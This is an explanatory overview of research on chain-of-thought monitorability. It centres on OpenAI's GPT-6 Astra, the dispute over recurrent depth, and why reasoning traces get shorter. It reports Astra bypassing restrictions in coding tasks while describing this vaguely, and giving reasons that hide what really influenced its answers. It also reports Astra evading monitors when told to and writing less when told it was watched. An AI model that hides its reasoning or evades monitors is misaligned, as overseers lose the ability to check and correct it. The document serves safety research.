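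A developer could therefore deploy the smaller model and accept higher computing costs and perhaps slightly weaker performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. One explanation is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. But OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium model didn't fit the trend well, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison.

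Follow-up questions may recover some of what a short chain of thought omits. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, then gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote before answering those questions. This improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort. The follow-up answers alone helped less, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers.

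### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from an expanded version of the same test suite, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The intervention tests used a filtering method from *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method reduces the influence of cases where random variation in the answers hides the effect of the intervention, a problem that weakened the hint tests in the previous section.

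At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. Most of the overall gap came from shorter chains of thought that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote an empty or nearly empty chain of thought more often.

Empty traces alone can lower the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of honest cases when there is text to read. If a quarter of the traces become empty and the monitor never flags an empty trace, it catches only 60% of misbehaviour and clears 92.5% of honest cases. Its score falls from 0.72 to about 0.56, even though the remaining text is as informative as before.

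OpenAI also compared the two models' chains of thought at similar lengths. Among longer chains, the gap largely closed on three tests: impossible coding tasks, health questions with missing evidence, and ShadeArena, where a model carries out a harmful side task during ordinary work. The gap remained on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included the patient's opinion. In those two tests, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of the change. After length training, Qwen3-4B similarly presented colleagues' supposed opinion as confirmation of its own diagnosis.

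When Astra got round a restriction in an impossible coding task, it often described this as ordinary modular programming, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the restriction. OpenAI considers Astra's wording somewhat ambiguous, but not necessarily deliberate concealment.

A length penalty would change how much a model writes, and comparing texts of equal length removes that difference. Astra writes less than Sol at the same effort setting, so it would generally need a higher setting to match Sol's length. The comparison shows that Astra usually reveals about as much as Sol when it writes as much, at least in longer texts, but it doesn't explain why Astra writes less.

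A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this gain was real, because on two tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But monitors that read everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does, generally did worse on Astra.

In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI takes the lower count as a sign that Astra is better aligned. That may well be right, but a model that is harder to monitor could also be flagged less often for the same behaviour.

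When OpenAI switched off Astra's reasoning, the model could also complete many more tasks than earlier models, including some that had to be answered immediately with a number, which left no room for working. UK AISI, which tested Astra for the system card, measured a time horizon for competition mathematics, which is roughly how long people take on problems that a model solves half the time. Without a chain of thought, it was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure may be inflated if some of the problems had appeared in its training data.

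Astra also has much more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told each model to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so a monitor could not tell from its text how it reached the answer. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitors, Astra was generally better at it than Sol.

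UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning had a more compressed style than that of earlier models and more often included phrases with no clear meaning. People could generally still understand it. The main problem for a monitor therefore seems to be missing text, though some of the remaining text is harder to interpret.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, looping its layers much as Huginn does. Fortune (2026) reported alarm among safety experts, who feared that less of the model's reasoning would appear in text.

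Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He accepted that monitorability was getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka points out that this doesn't confirm that Astra loops its layers, because a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit his description.

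*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post written just before the release, describes Pachocki's figure as reassuring. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once, and the post argues that there is no reason to expect it to be harder to monitor. According to the post, The Information reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

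The post also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worried that the low depth might be only a setting. If OpenAI had trained Astra to benefit from many loops, it could later run the model with more of them after little or no further training. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes pretraining slower and more expensive, whereas a developer might train a looped model with few loops and then run it with many. Greenblatt also asked whether the design would make much greater depth a natural choice in later models, and whether Astra's hidden reasoning had improved faster than the trend.

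UK AISI's measurement partly answers Greenblatt's last question, because a rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is very large, but it doesn't show that loops caused the rise. The post cites an estimate, from experiments on open-weight models, that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the time horizon without written reasoning. Astra's gain over Sol is just over three doublings, so by this estimate a gain of that size would require about 2.3 times as many layers.

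The calculation is only a rough guide. According to the post, extra loops would probably help less than extra layers, and the experiments behind the estimate had several confounders. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol. But if the estimate is roughly right, a moderate increase in depth could substantially increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, so staying within a factor of two of GPT-4 is less reassuring than it sounds.

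Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher quoted in the post, raised a related objection before Pachocki's figure was widely discussed. He had asked specialists in circuit complexity, the study of what calculations of limited depth can do, and they thought that a limit on depth gives strong guarantees only if it is very low. By contrast, the post also cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors on one benchmark would take six to eight times as many layers. An improved ability to solve mathematics without text doesn't translate directly into an improved ability to evade monitors.

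It is also unclear whether developers will want many more loops. Huginn averaged 32 during training, but Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. A small number may be the best use of computing power at present. The post drew much of this history from a summary written for it by an AI model, and it reports finding no direct test of whether more loops would help a model as large as Astra.

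### Whether stronger models simply need less text

Raschka offers a less worrying explanation for Astra's short reasoning. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, yet nobody seems to have worried that Sol was much harder to interpret.

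This is a good reason not to treat every short chain of thought as a warning. But in OpenAI's experiment on model size, small models that reasoned at length were easier to monitor than large models of equal ability that reasoned briefly, which suggests that Sol may be harder to monitor than Luna. People may have been unconcerned about Sol only because they hadn't compared it with Luna.

Greater efficiency also doesn't easily explain Astra's answers on the health questions. A model that makes fewer errors has fewer failed attempts to record, but it could still mention that the patient's opinion affected its answer. Astra gave a different reason for its answers, even when it wrote as much as Sol.

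Raschka is closer to the critics on looping. Raschka acknowledges that a model that makes more passes through its layers may need to write fewer intermediate tokens, so that more of its computation happens where nobody can read it as text. But a larger model would have the same effect. The important question for monitoring is how much a model can do between tokens, by whatever means.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's fullest account of why the company can rely less on chains of thought. Better pretraining has made models much more capable without written reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they now reason while using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between them and the private reasoning it tries to leave unsupervised.

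This list includes neither looping nor a length penalty. Pachocki is defending OpenAI's decisions, but his account isn't especially flattering to the company, because it implies that ordinary progress in AI will keep making the problem worse.

### What OpenAI and UK AISI found next

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) followed in November. It examines two indirect measures: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI calls them imperfect substitutes for monitorability. A model may be able to solve a problem without a chain of thought and still write out all its reasoning.

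Models that predicted text better after pretraining, measured by perplexity, were better at reasoning without text. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

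In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture had not caused the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning text. It did not make the same claim about Astra's ability to reason without text, which the November study shows architecture can affect. A change in architecture could therefore have contributed to Astra's short reasoning, even if Pachocki is right that monitorability would have declined without one.

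The finding on reinforcement learning also casts some doubt on an earlier result about length penalties. Anwar and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B followed restrictions on its reasoning text more often after they trained it to write less. If reinforcement learning can have this effect by itself, the length penalty may not have caused the whole increase. Giving the model the same training without the penalty would help to separate the two effects.

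In a 5 December post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning, and asked every leading AI company to publish this relationship for its own models. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so a developer could hardly avoid this effect without giving up some of the improvement.

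UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond Astra. In pre-release tests, frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning and had more control over what their reasoning showed. AISI also concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* is more pessimistic, arguing that OpenAI has no promising backup plan and that monitoring chains of thought will probably never be easier than it is now.

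### Three causes of a short trace

A chain of thought can be short because training penalised length, because the model is more capable, or because it has moved computation into its hidden states. Raschka illustrates the differences with a puzzle: find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. One model writes that it will try 5 and 5, finds that they multiply to 25, then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions.

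A more capable model might try 3 and 7 first and write out the check, making its text shorter because there was no failed attempt to record. Another model might test several pairs in its hidden states and write only "3 and 7". It has done much the same work, but a monitor can't see it. A model trained with a length penalty could produce either text, or skip the check altogether. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the trace itself to tell why it is short.

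| Cause | What happened to the missing text | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Training made it costly to write | A difference between two models trained identically except for the penalty |
| Greater ability | The model no longer needs it, for example because it makes fewer false starts | Fewer failed attempts, with the successful reasoning still written out |
| Computation in hidden states | The model still does the work but doesn't write it | Correct answers to similar problems with little or no written reasoning |

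The best-supported explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning is that it can do more computation in its hidden states. Its results with reasoning switched off show this ability directly, and its empty chains of thought are what we would expect if it often computes this way. Greater skill at solving problems probably explains some of the shortening too, since Astra reaches the same accuracy as Sol with fewer tokens. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that seems to find the right approach immediately may have considered and rejected others in its hidden states.

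The sources discussed here don't establish whether OpenAI trained Astra with a length penalty. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that there had been no significant direct pressure from grading the chain of thought. This assurance may not cover length penalties, because a program can count tokens without judging their content. The rule Pachocki describes against supervising the reasoning process may not cover them either. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the things that could reduce monitorability, so OpenAI was aware of the risk.

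Other causes are possible. In one test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought but did not tell it to hide anything, and Astra wrote much less.

Several causes can also act together. A length penalty mainly removes text that a model writes from habit and doesn't need. A penalty that removes little from today's reasoning could therefore remove much more from a later model that can do more without writing out its reasoning.
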